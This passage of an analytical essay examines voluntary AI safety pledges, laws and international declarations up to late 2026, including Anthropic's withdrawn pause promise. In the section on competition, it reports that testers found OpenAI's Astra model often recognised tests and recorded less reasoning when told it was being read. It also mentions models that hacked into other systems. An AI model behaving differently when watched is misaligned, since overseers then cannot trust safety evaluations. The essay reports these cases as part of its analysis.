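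The signatories praised the accord in different ways. Amodei spoke of "very real risks" and said that the country could "win safely". Huang saw no conflict between innovation and safety. Zuckerberg was more modest, calling the accord "a start" and something "that the whole industry could come to", as NDTV Profit's *'Incredible Benefits' To 'Real Risks'* (2026) reported. Rugaber and colleagues note that he and Huang had played down the dangers that Amodei and Musk had warned about. The accord needed wording that all six companies could accept, which helps to explain why it sets no limit on the speed of development.

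Schumer had said before the lunch that it would be "an utter failure" unless it produced "real guardrails", and an accord without penalties is unlikely to have met that standard. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball interpreted the outcome as a US decision to keep relying on self-regulation.

The third layer also lets each company set the standard it is audited against, a weakness that probably undermined certification in the chemical industry. The auditor assesses whether the company's controls are "operating as intended", so a developer with lax controls that work as designed could pass. The layer added little for Anthropic and OpenAI anyway, because they had promised two weeks earlier to admit embedded evaluators.

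### Whose regulation did the accord head off?

The accord has several features the pre-emption account predicts. It came when lawmakers were most active, it asked for less than their bills did, and the companies signed it beside the president and the Speaker of the House. But the companies had little to fear from a federal law while Trump was in office. He had promised that morning not to limit AI, and he could veto whatever Congress passed. Mike Johnson, who controls which bills reach a vote in the House, had said the day before that "we do not need a moratorium". In the model, a campaign for a federal law would have been very expensive, so firms should have offered almost nothing.

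The politicians may have needed the accord more than the companies did. Five weeks before an election, it let Trump show anxious voters that he had acted, without supporting a law he opposed. The companies had reason to please him. Brockman and his wife had given $25 million in 2025 to a political committee that supports Trump, and the administration had shown that February, in its treatment of Anthropic, what could happen to a company it fell out with. The companies may also have been thinking about later presidents, or about the states, where governors were already signing laws.

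Part of the text can also be explained without any wish to head off regulation. The clause about models that hack into other systems describes what models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had recently done. Companies would want controls against that even if no legislator had noticed.

### Developers that asked for laws

Several developers have supported laws that make their pledges compulsory, which suggests that pledges are not only a way of avoiding regulation. The clearest case is California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, exactly a year before the accord. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, report serious safety incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million. Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed, arguing that it would formalise what leading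 developers already did.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed that December, is similar and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. OpenAI and Anthropic both expressed support for it. In Europe, the AI Act requires the makers of the most capable models to assess and reduce severe risks. A code of practice from July 2025 explains how, and its safety chapter calls for a framework with risk levels defined in advance, much as the Seoul pledge did. Companies that choose not to sign the code must still meet the Act's requirements, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies that ignore them.

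In all three places, a document that developers had first promised voluntarily became a legal requirement. Legislators could copy the companies' practice, and the companies could hardly call it unworkable. The voluntary measure made a law easier to pass, which is the reverse of what the model predicts.

A more sceptical account is that the pledges limited what the laws would require. In 2024, California's legislature passed a stronger bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down and let the state sue over serious harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, Anthropic gave it only qualified support after winning amendments, and Newsom vetoed it. Developers accepted the law that passed a year later, which mostly required them to publish and report, and so added little to what they had already promised. This looks like partial pre-emption, in which voluntary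 frameworks didn't prevent regulation but may have made a milder version look sufficient.

Turning a pledge into law can also weaken it. Under SB 53, a developer writes its own framework and must then obey it. A strict promise therefore creates a legal risk that a vague one does not, which gives any developer revising its framework a reason to promise less. A month after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, but there is no evidence that the law influenced that decision.

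Political spending is better evidence of what companies want than testimony, because it costs money. Brockman is among the main backers of Leading the Future, a political committee that started in 2025 with more than $100 million and opposes strict state laws on AI. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group that supports candidates who favour regulation. Brockman and Amodei both signed the September accord, so companies probably don't all make pledges for the same reason. Some signatories may have wanted the accord as a substitute for law, and others as a step towards it.

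### The bills in Congress

Congress had not passed a law on frontier AI by 4 December 2026. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones, and none would override stronger state laws. They differ in what else they would require:

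- The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards.
- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would make developers get approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

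All three go well beyond the accord. According to Transformer, the SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer and the other two have none. Most of the act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would not apply to developers until the middle of 2028.

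## Why do governments sign AI safety declarations?

A company may promise restraint to put off a law, but a government can pass the law itself, so its reasons for signing a declaration that creates no legal duty are less obvious. One reason is that laws largely stop at borders. Most governments have no frontier developer to regulate, and a declaration is one of the few ways they can try to influence companies in California or Hangzhou. Signing a declaration or hosting a summit can also bring a government prestige, reassure its voters or put pressure on a rival, even if AI becomes no safer.

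### Who signed and who refused

| Declaration | United States | China | Britain | France |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Signed | Signed | Signed, as host | Signed |
| Seoul ministers' statement, May 2024 | Signed | Did not sign | Signed, as co-host | Signed |
| Paris, February 2025 | Did not sign | Signed | Did not sign | Signed, as host |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed |
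| Call for Control, September 2026 | Did not sign | Did not sign | Did not sign | Did not sign |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Did not sign | Did not sign | Did not sign | Signed, as host |

Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, pushed for the Bletchley summit. In June 2023 he said he wanted Britain to be the "geographical home" of global AI safety regulation. He invited China over objections from his own party, arguing that a serious strategy had to include all the leading AI powers. The United States and China both signed the summit's declaration, which was easy because it committed them to little beyond research and further meetings. China stayed out of a narrower agreement at the same summit, in which ten countries, the European Union and several developers backed government testing of new models.

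In Seoul, governments went into more detail. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* lists 27 countries and the European Union, but not China, as signatories of the ministers' statement. The signatories agreed that a model could pose severe risks if it gave meaningful help to people trying to make chemical or biological weapons. Michelle Donelan, the British minister, said that countries would work together on thresholds "where risks become severe", according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 27 nations and EU to set red lines*. The countries had not settled on any thresholds by the Paris summit nine months later. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an account of the Paris discussions on the OECD's website, says that how to measure such thresholds and what to do when a model crosses one were still open questions.

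The Paris statement of February 2025 contained less about safety. China signed it, but the United States and Britain refused. JD Vance, the US vice-president, told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry and warned other countries against working with authoritarian governments on AI. Britain gave almost the opposite reason, saying that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security.

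A year later, at a summit in New Delhi, more than 80 countries, including all four in the table, endorsed a declaration about spreading the benefits of AI. Michael Kratsios, a White House adviser, told the summit that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. The United States still signed, which suggests that the declaration required little.

### The September 2026 statement

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, organised the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, which they released on 21 September during the UN General Assembly. News reports differ on the number of signatories. InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026) reports 22 countries, while *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports 21 countries and the European Commission.

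Twenty countries signed the statement, according to the text published by the President of the Republic of Finland. It lists 22 signatories, including Ursula von der Leyen, who signed for the Commission, and both the president and the prime minister of Finland. Stubb's office also gave the number of countries as 20 in *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). A count of 21 could come from counting Finland twice or from a later endorsement, since the statement stayed open to new ones.

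The organisers wanted the United States and China to join eventually and made choices to keep that possible. InfoCom, relaying an interview with Politico, reports that they decided not to ask for a slowdown. Stubb personally favoured a new body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, but left its form open because some governments distrust the UN. He said he worried about biological weapons made with AI's help, cyberattacks by AI agents, and autonomous weapons.

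The day after the release, Donald Trump rejected international control of AI in his speech to the General Assembly, calling it a "globalist scheme" (Xinhua, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026). China, India, Japan, South Korea, Britain and France also did not sign. ChannelNews' *Plus de 20 pays signent une déclaration appelant à une régulation mondiale* (2026) suggests that France and Britain did not object in principle but wanted to lead their own texts.

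France's later actions support this. The country had called a Security Council meeting on AI for 23 September, and in November Emmanuel Macron launched the Paris Call, which addresses many of the same issues as the September statement. The five other governments that signed the Paris Call had all signed that statement, which France could also have signed seven weeks earlier.

### Britain, from Bletchley to Manchester

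Britain has changed its position more often than most countries. It hosted the first summit, co-hosted the second and refused to sign at the third. In 2026 it signed in New Delhi but then joined neither the September statement nor the Paris Call, even though its prime minister, Andy Burnham, took part in the remote meeting that launched the Call, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). By then Burnham had his own plan for a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. He wants leaders of the G20, the group of large economies, to agree to it when they meet on 27 and 28 November 2027, during Britain's presidency of the group.

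Burnham set out four aims to a committee of MPs on 30 November 2026. As 10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* describes them, they are:

1. People can tell when AI is going wrong and can step in.
2. Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
4. AI serves the public, for instance in medicine, and bad actors can't get hold of it.

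The first three are close to what the September 2026 statement asked for. So Britain's objection that the 2025 Paris text was too vague about security can't explain why Britain declined to sign the September statement.

Fear of harm partly motivated Burnham. He came to office in the summer of 2026 without much interest in AI. One official told Politico that he "didn't give a damn" about it at first, according to Enikos' Greek-language account, *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*. Allies say reports of rapid progress gradually changed his mind, and a source told Politico that a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions in late November made the danger seem immediate. The government is treating that attack as AI-enabled, though investigators have not established who was responsible. Burnham also told MPs that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted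 attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, according to International Business Times UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*.

Britain has little control over the companies that make the models. Its AI Security Institute tests frontier models only when developers provide them. In September, The Business Times' *UK's Burnham to announce new AI defence partnership with US* noted that Anthropic had reportedly withheld its latest model from the institute. A country in this position has good reason to want a rule that other governments would also enforce.

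Britain's plan has a fairly clear appeal as a way to gain standing, whereas exposure to harm doesn't explain why it wanted its own agreement instead of joining Finland's. The National points out that Britain can't match American or Chinese computing power and has tried to put itself at the centre of the debate instead. Burnham's model is Gordon Brown, who built much of his reputation by chairing the G20 during the financial crisis. A person familiar with the talks told Politico that success would be a huge victory for "middle powers".

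A more generous explanation is that Britain stayed out so that it could mediate between Washington and Beijing. Burnham told the UN that Britain would be an "honest broker", according to ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"* (2026). Both governments would have to be willing to talk to it, and signing a statement that Trump was about to denounce would not have helped. But Burnham was also announcing a defence partnership on AI with the United States that same week. Britain's public statements don't show whether it stayed out to protect its chances of a larger agreement or its relationship with Trump.

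Domestic politics seems to have affected the timing. Byrne (2026), in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, writes that many of the prime minister's principles had appeared in an MPs' report on AI safety two weeks earlier. Politico's sources say Burnham's team worked on the four aims over the weekend before the hearing. Some officials thought he mainly needed an announcement for a 90-minute session, though his allies reject that.

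Parliament has also been pressing for stronger oversight at home. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government has decided to seek international agreement before legislating. That order may be sensible, since a British law alone could drive investment elsewhere without making American models safer. It also lets ministers postpone legislation, the part that would have drawbacks for Britain. Burnham plans to agree safeguards in November 2027, although he told the MPs that would be too late.

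### Does exposure and cost explain who signs?

Sprinz and Vaahtoranta's account of environmental politics, described earlier, predicts that countries push for strict rules when they are vulnerable and the rules are cheap for them. For AI, this describes countries without a leading developer. They would suffer from a cyberattack or an engineered disease as much as any other country, but a limit on frontier models would cost their industries little, while the United States and China would bear most of the cost.

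Finland and Norway fit the prediction well, as do other signatories such as Ireland, Kenya and Moldova. Norway had campaigned for years against sulphur from other countries' power stations, and it now wanted limits on other countries' AI models. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, gave a reason that would also apply to acid rain. According to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*, he wrote that effective safeguards need international cooperation because the risks cross borders.

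The American and Chinese absences in September also fit the scheme, although its definitions should make both countries intermediates rather than draggers, since they are hardly less vulnerable than Finland. The United States behaves like a dragger because its president considers the risk a "hoax", so his government sees only the drawbacks.

Several cases don't fit:

- The United States signed in Seoul under Joe Biden and refused a weaker text in Paris under Donald Trump. The cost of limits to American companies had not changed much in those nine months, but the president had.
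- Japan, South Korea and India have no developer at the frontier to match the American or Chinese ones, but did not sign in September. South Korea's president used his UN speech to talk about sharing the benefits of AI, and offered to establish a global AI hub.
- The United Arab Emirates signed, although it has its own developer and is spending heavily on data centres.
- France has Mistral AI, and Macron told the UN that his country intended to take part in the race. He nevertheless brokered the Paris Call.

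One problem is that signatures are a poor test of the scheme, which was built to explain who wants strict rules, because none of these texts contains a strict rule. A government that would lose a great deal from limits on AI can still sign a declaration that sets none. Refusals are somewhat more informative, because a government that refuses attracts criticism it could easily have avoided by signing.

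China's record shows why signatures should be read with this caution. It signed at Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi, but not the more specific texts of Seoul or September 2026. It has also put forward its own plans, including a World AI Cooperation Organization, proposed in July 2025. Chinese officials say they favour global governance through the UN, more help for developing countries and an end to what they regard as attempts to shut China out of the technology. This position lets China support cooperation in general while avoiding particular limits. It also embarrasses Washington, especially at a summit where the United States refuses to sign, so rivalry can lead a state to sign as well as to refuse.

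The scheme also understates how much limits could hurt countries without a developer. These countries depend on American models, and the US government can influence who gets them. iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* reported that G7 leaders, meeting in Evian in June 2026, discussed a "trusted partners" arrangement that would give other countries access to advanced American models. Security officials were worried about Mythos, an Anthropic model that is very good at finding flaws in software. A government that needs such a model to defend its networks will hesitate to antagonize the country that supplies it.

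Of the four motives, exposure to harm best explains why smaller states keep asking for standards and outside testing. The wish to host explains why there are so many separate texts, and rivalry explains most of what the United States and China do. The effect of domestic opinion is the least clear. American voters were also alarmed in September 2026, and Trump responded by signing an accord with companies while rejecting the UN statement. Public alarm may therefore force a government to act without determining what it does.

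Canada's actions that month are a small example of how much signing a statement can differ from making policy. Canada signed the September statement, and its prime minister, Mark Carney, had been talking to other leaders about a "technology stability" board. But when journalists asked the country's AI minister whether Canada was leading these efforts, he pointed to domestic legislation, including planned rules for chatbots, and to $150 million for the researcher Yoshua Bengio's work on safer AI (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*).

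### What the declarations produced

The most useful result so far is probably the safety institutes, government bodies that test models. Britain and the United States announced theirs around the Bletchley summit. In April 2024 the two agreed to run joint red-teaming exercises and share data for evaluations. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) notes that other countries copied the arrangement. At Seoul, ten countries and the European Union signed a statement of intent to work together on the science of AI safety, according to the Prime Minister of Canada (2024). A network of institutes followed in November 2024.

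Governments have since changed their emphasis. Britain renamed its body the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the United States dropped "safety" from the name of its own a few months later. The international network of these institutes is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new names matter less than access to models, but they reflect what the Trump administration would tolerate.

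Bletchley also led to the International AI Safety Report, an evidence review that Bengio chairs. The UN General Assembly set up a separate scientific panel in August 2025, along with an annual dialogue between governments. The panel published a preliminary report in July 2026, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Pushing For Global Consensus On Setting The Rules For AI* (2026). These reports give governments a common account of the risks, which the ozone negotiators also needed, but they don't oblige anyone to act on it.

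Critics say the declarations mostly repeat one another, and a comparison of the 2026 texts supports this. The September statement, the Paris Call and Burnham's four aims all call for independent evaluation and incident reporting. The Paris Call lists five earlier processes that it builds on, including the Seoul pledge and the September statement. CeSIA, a French safety group, said the Paris Call lacked teeth, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

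The Paris Call added the signatures of developers and a plan for a public store of risk assessments. Its wording differs slightly between published versions. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists verification among the matters on which governments urgently need results, but the version in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) omits the word.

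Successive declarations can be a sign of progress if each goes a little further than the last. Turobov argues this about the G20 in *The G20's Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race* (2025). His group analysed 71 official G20 documents from 2016 to 2024 and found that each presidency built on the previous one's work, and that no document described AI in the language of competition, race or rivalry. He takes this as evidence that governments deliberately kept AI out of their other quarrels, but they may also have left out the one subject on which they disagreed. The United States didn't attend the next G20 summit, in Johannesburg in November 2025, and declined to join its declaration, partly because of a dispute with the host, according to the Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance*.

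Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the German campaign group AlgorithmWatch, objects to the whole approach. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he argues that a global agreement would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on. He thinks governments have lost control of companies rather than of a technology, and that the European Union and the United States could deal with those companies now by enforcing existing laws, including those against hacking. His argument is persuasive when applied to the European Commission, which signed the September statement and can already fine developers. Kenya and Moldova have no such power over OpenAI, so a declaration may be their best available option.

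### An AI agreement on the Paris model

There are several proposals for a stronger agreement. Stubb prefers an agency that would resemble those that inspect nuclear facilities. Carney's proposed board sounds like the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 created in 2009 to coordinate financial regulators. Amodei told the Security Council in September that governments should start with narrow agreements everyone could support, such as a ban on using AI to design biological weapons, and then add ways to check compliance and shared tests for loss of control.

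Governments could also copy the pledge and review system of the Paris climate agreement. They would accept a shared aim, such as keeping AI under human control, and strengthen their own measures towards it every few years. The scientific panels could do for AI what the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for the climate. The main attraction is that countries with very different laws could join. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, similarly said after the Paris Call meeting that states could take different approaches to monitoring models.

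Burnham's plan is somewhat like this, because G20 members would agree on principles and each would put them into practice at home. He says the method worked after the 2008 financial crisis, but those reforms relied on common numbers. Under the rules the G20 endorsed in 2010, banks everywhere were to hold core capital worth at least 4.5% of their risk-adjusted assets. A country could not set a lower minimum for itself and report on its progress towards that. Every member had also already lost a great deal of money in the crisis, whereas AI has not caused them such losses.

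The strongest objection to self-chosen targets is that if one of the two leading powers slows down in an AI race, it may just hand the lead to the other. By contrast, a country that cuts its carbon emissions helps the climate a little even if others do nothing.

Suppose two powers each consider delaying their most dangerous work by a month. A delay by either side makes a disaster less likely, which is worth 2 to each of them. The side that delays loses 1 in postponed benefits. If only one side delays, it loses another 3 because its rival gets ahead, and the rival gains 3.

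| | Rival delays | Rival does not delay |
|---|---|---|
| **Delay** | 2 + 2 − 1 = 3 | 2 − 1 − 3 = −2 |
| **Do not delay** | 2 + 3 = 5 | 0 |

Each power is better off not delaying, whatever its rival does, so if each sets its own target, both will choose zero delay. Both will then comply perfectly, and reviewers will be able to report only that the targets are low. A joint delay would leave each side better off by 3, but each would need to know that the other was keeping to it, because a side that cheated would gain 5.

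Self-chosen targets could work if a month's delay were worth 5 to each side instead of 2, because a power would then gain 1 by delaying alone. But governments would have to be much more frightened than they are to value delay that highly. Mesazhi's *Njëzet vende propozojnë një organ mbikëqyrës global* reports that by September 2026 the US and Chinese governments had both rejected calls to slow down, although senior officials from the two countries met that month and promised further talks on AI safety.

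The objection is also weaker for measures that don't affect the lead. A country that makes its developers test whether their models could help someone make biological weapons protects its own people first, and gives its rival little advantage. Roughly the same is true of reporting serious incidents, provided the reports don't reveal how a model works. A Paris-style agreement might work reasonably well for these measures, and peer review could embarrass governments that did nothing. It would be a poor way to limit the speed of AI development, because that would require a common limit that each of the two powers could check the other was following.

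Burnham's officials seem to have a similar view. Politico describes a two-stage approach. The first stage would set technical standards, which the companies could largely supervise themselves, and the second would be a formal agreement on regulation. People involved expect the United States, China or both to resist the second stage. The first is due to begin with standards that the AI Security Institute publishes before the G20 leaders meet in Miami in December 2026, but nobody expects a separate session on AI there. One Labour MP complained that the Chinese and American governments had no idea what Britain wanted from the G20.

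## Do developers keep their pledges when keeping them is costly?

A government that chooses its own target can comply by setting an easy one, and so can a developer that writes its own safety framework. Compliance is more informative when the company loses sales or time by complying. Most of the promises companies made to the White House in 2023 required little sacrifice, so they are a lenient first test.

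### How companies scored on the White House promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies that made the eight promises. They were the original seven, eight more that joined in September 2023, and Apple, which joined in July 2024. The paper turned the promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the pledge's own wording. For example, the promise to protect model weights became three questions: whether a company keeps the weights in a secure environment, whether it runs a programme to detect insider threats, and whether it limits access to staff who need it.

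A company earned a point if material it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it met the indicator. Two researchers separately scored every company and agreed on about three-quarters of the 480 scores. The whole team settled the rest by discussion.

The average company scored 53%. OpenAI came top with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%.

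| Promise | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated sound and images | 92% |
| Reporting publicly on models | 64% |
| Research on harms to society | 55% |
| Sharing information about dangers | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 35% |
| Helping with society's largest problems | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 17% |

The 92% average is inflated because companies that make no sound or images received those points automatically. The eight companies that do make them averaged 84%. Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps promote them. Far fewer showed evidence of more demanding work. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had red-teamed their models for all the risks that the pledge lists, and only those two showed that they shared non-public information with the government.

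The study gives the score for protecting model weights as 17% in its summary but 23% in its tables. The whole difference comes from Palantir, a data-analysis company, which gets zero in the text and full marks in the tables. Either way, the score is the lowest of the eight scores.

### What the scores can't show

A zero means the researchers found no adequate evidence in the company's own publications, which doesn't prove that the company broke its promise. Only the promise on public reporting required companies to publish anything, so a company could keep the other seven without telling anyone. Some of the 16 companies also train few models of their own and have few weights to guard.

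A score of zero for rewarding outsiders who report problems is harder to excuse, because a bounty works only if people know about it. Eight companies showed no evidence of offering one for flaws in their AI systems. This also fits poorly with the idea that companies keep the promises outsiders can see, since bounties are easy to see and fairly cheap.

A company could also earn a point without keeping its word. Wang and colleagues gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct contradicted them, and they used no leaks or press reports. OpenAI therefore earned the point for advancing safety research, although its team working on superhuman AI had never received the computing power the company had separately promised it.

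The study can't show that the pledge caused any of this conduct, because it has no scores from before July 2023 and no comparison with similar companies that made no promises. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that joined that September. Two extra months under the pledge are unlikely to explain such a large gap. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first seven were already doing more of what the pledge asked. The studies of Responsible Care had the same problem. As a partial remedy, Wang and colleagues suggest that six months after a pledge, companies report what they did to carry it out, and especially what they changed because of it.

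Companies have published much more since 2024, partly because California and the European Union now require some of it. Anthropic and OpenAI have also let in embedded evaluators, who can see what public documents don't contain. But better documents don't always mean better protection. Anthropic scored 67% for protecting its weights, level with OpenAI and Microsoft. In November 2026 it announced that it had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, as Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety work*. Amodei said the number was typical of what AI-driven searches were finding across the industry. If so, companies with respectable scores in 2024 probably had thousands of flaws they didn't know about.

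### The Seoul deadline

The Seoul signatories owed safety frameworks by February 2025. METR's index of these frameworks, in a version that still lists xAI's as a draft, includes documents from eleven of the twenty signatories. One of the eleven, Magic, joined after the Seoul summit, so at most ten of the sixteen original signatories met the deadline, or at most nine if xAI's draft doesn't count.

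IBM had summarised its existing practices and Samsung had published a framework for AI on its own devices, but METR did not list either with the others. Mistral AI, Inflection, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre in the United Arab Emirates, had not published frameworks.

The Midas Project reached a harsher verdict, partly because it also counted Meta, whose published framework it considered inadequate.

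METR had counted only twelve companies with published frameworks by late 2025. The number has probably risen since, because some signatories now need a framework to comply with the law. A framework published for that reason is poor evidence that the company would have kept its pledge without the legal requirement.

Writing a framework takes staff time but needn't delay a product, so the effort alone doesn't explain why eight of the twenty signatories were still absent from METR's count. They also faced no penalty for missing the deadline, and few customers would have noticed.

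### If a rival cuts corners

Some frameworks include a clause that lets the developer relax its rules if a competitor takes fewer precautions. Google warned that its measures might depend on what other companies adopted. OpenAI added a clause of this kind in 2025. According to *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026), it lets the company loosen its safety requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without such requirements.

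Before making an adjustment, OpenAI would have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, and satisfy itself that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. From October 2024, Anthropic's policy had a similar clause, which also required the company to acknowledge the danger publicly and press the US government to regulate.

These clauses have a reasonable justification. If a dangerous system is already on sale, a second company that holds back loses business and prevents little harm. Announcing the exception in advance is also more honest than quietly making one later.

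But the clauses let the least careful company weaken everyone's standards. Suppose three developers each promise a safeguard unless a rival releases a comparable model without it. A fourth developer that promised nothing can then free all three from their promises by releasing such a model. The conditional pledges described earlier avoid this if a group large enough to benefit agrees to continue without the holdouts. Each developer also decides for itself whether the condition has been met, when it has a commercial reason to say yes. The Seoul text contains no exception for competition.

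Competition can affect a decision even if nobody invokes a clause. According to Rodriguez, safety testers found that OpenAI's Astra model could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

The release did not clearly breach the Seoul pledge, which lets each company judge the remaining risk of its own models. OpenAI cancelled a later version, Astra 6.1, in September 2026 after the model failed internal tests, but it had gone ahead with the earlier release despite inconclusive test results. Inconclusive results may become the most common kind as models get better at recognising tests.

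### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 contained one of the firmest promises any developer had made. It defined "AI Safety Levels" (ASLs), sets of safeguards that became stricter as models became more capable. The company committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to meet the required level.

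Anthropic first dropped a smaller part of the policy, its 2023 promise to define the fourth level, ASL-4, by the time it reached the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 safeguards, and Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that ASL-4 still lacked a full definition. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. The company later added that its current policy did set capability thresholds for ASL-4. Those thresholds came without the detailed warning tests that the 2023 policy had also promised. Anthropic's main list of changes did not mention dropping the promise, but a marked-up copy linked from the same page did.

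Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026. Its new policy (Anthropic, 2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company set itself goals that it called "nonbinding but publicly-declared" and promised to grade its own progress. It also promised to report on the risks of its models every three to six months, with outside expert review in certain circumstances, though its models at the time did not yet require that review. The policy did not rule out stopping, and TIME reported that Anthropic would delay development if its leaders thought both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

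Besides the competition that Jared Kaplan complained of, Anthropic gave several reasons for the change:

- It often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests for dangerous biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was ambiguous too, and by the time such studies finished, more powerful models were available.
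- Governments had moved slowly. The company had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade officials and other developers to act, and this had mostly not happened.
- One company might be unable to meet the highest levels alone. Anthropic cited the research institute RAND, which considers it "currently not possible" to protect model weights against the most capable state attackers.

Anthropic said it could have defined the higher levels loosely enough to make compliance easy, but this would have gone against the spirit of the policy.

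The case for calling this a broken promise is that the promise was meant for these circumstances. If a developer can't secure a model, or can't tell how dangerous it is, a pause is the obvious precaution. Anthropic instead treated the difficulty as a reason to remove the pause requirement, and by its own account did so before it reached the levels where the old rule would have been hardest to follow. It also can't easily claim it was surprised, because it writes that it recognised from the start that it probably couldn't meet some later requirements alone, and hoped governments would help by then.

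In Anthropic's defence, there is no public evidence that it ever trained a model in violation of the rule. It announced and explained the change, as companies agreed to do under the Seoul pledge when they revise their approach. It had always described the policy as open to revision, and the clause about competitors already allowed it to depart from the rule. It had also met one demanding requirement in May 2025 by putting in place the ASL-3 safeguards, which include filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons.

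"Withdrawn" therefore seems more accurate than "broken", but the distinction helps Anthropic only a little. A promise to pause is useful to other people because it applies when the company would rather continue. They can't safely rely on it if the company can withdraw it as such a time approaches.

Anthropic remains a signatory to the Seoul pledge, which commits it not to develop or deploy a model if it can't keep the risk below its thresholds. That commitment is hard to reconcile with a policy that leaves some of the strictest safeguards as recommendations for the industry, unless the company sets its thresholds to fit the policy. Amodei wrote in November 2026 that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but he didn't specify what evidence would persuade him.

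### A delay that no pledge required

Nine months after dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic did something close to what it had promised when it delayed pretraining its next model from November until at least January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model acquires its basic abilities from a large body of data. In the passage StanislavKrym reproduces, Amodei says the company had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security for the next generation of models than it had at the time, and that no incident prompted the decision.

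The delay took staff and computing resources as well as time. Mathur reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security projects and was moving more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders. It also set up restricted computing clusters to make its most sensitive models harder to steal. Smaller-scale research continued, which would make up for part of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). The company said it would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its security by January.

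Anthropic had made a longer sacrifice earlier in the year. In an October post quoted by Tech Trenches, Amodei said the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June. He thought that by doing so it had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

The November delay probably does little to postpone dangerous AI. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, used its model of AI progress to estimate that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is much shorter than the six-week delay because only the pretraining run has to wait, while other research continues.

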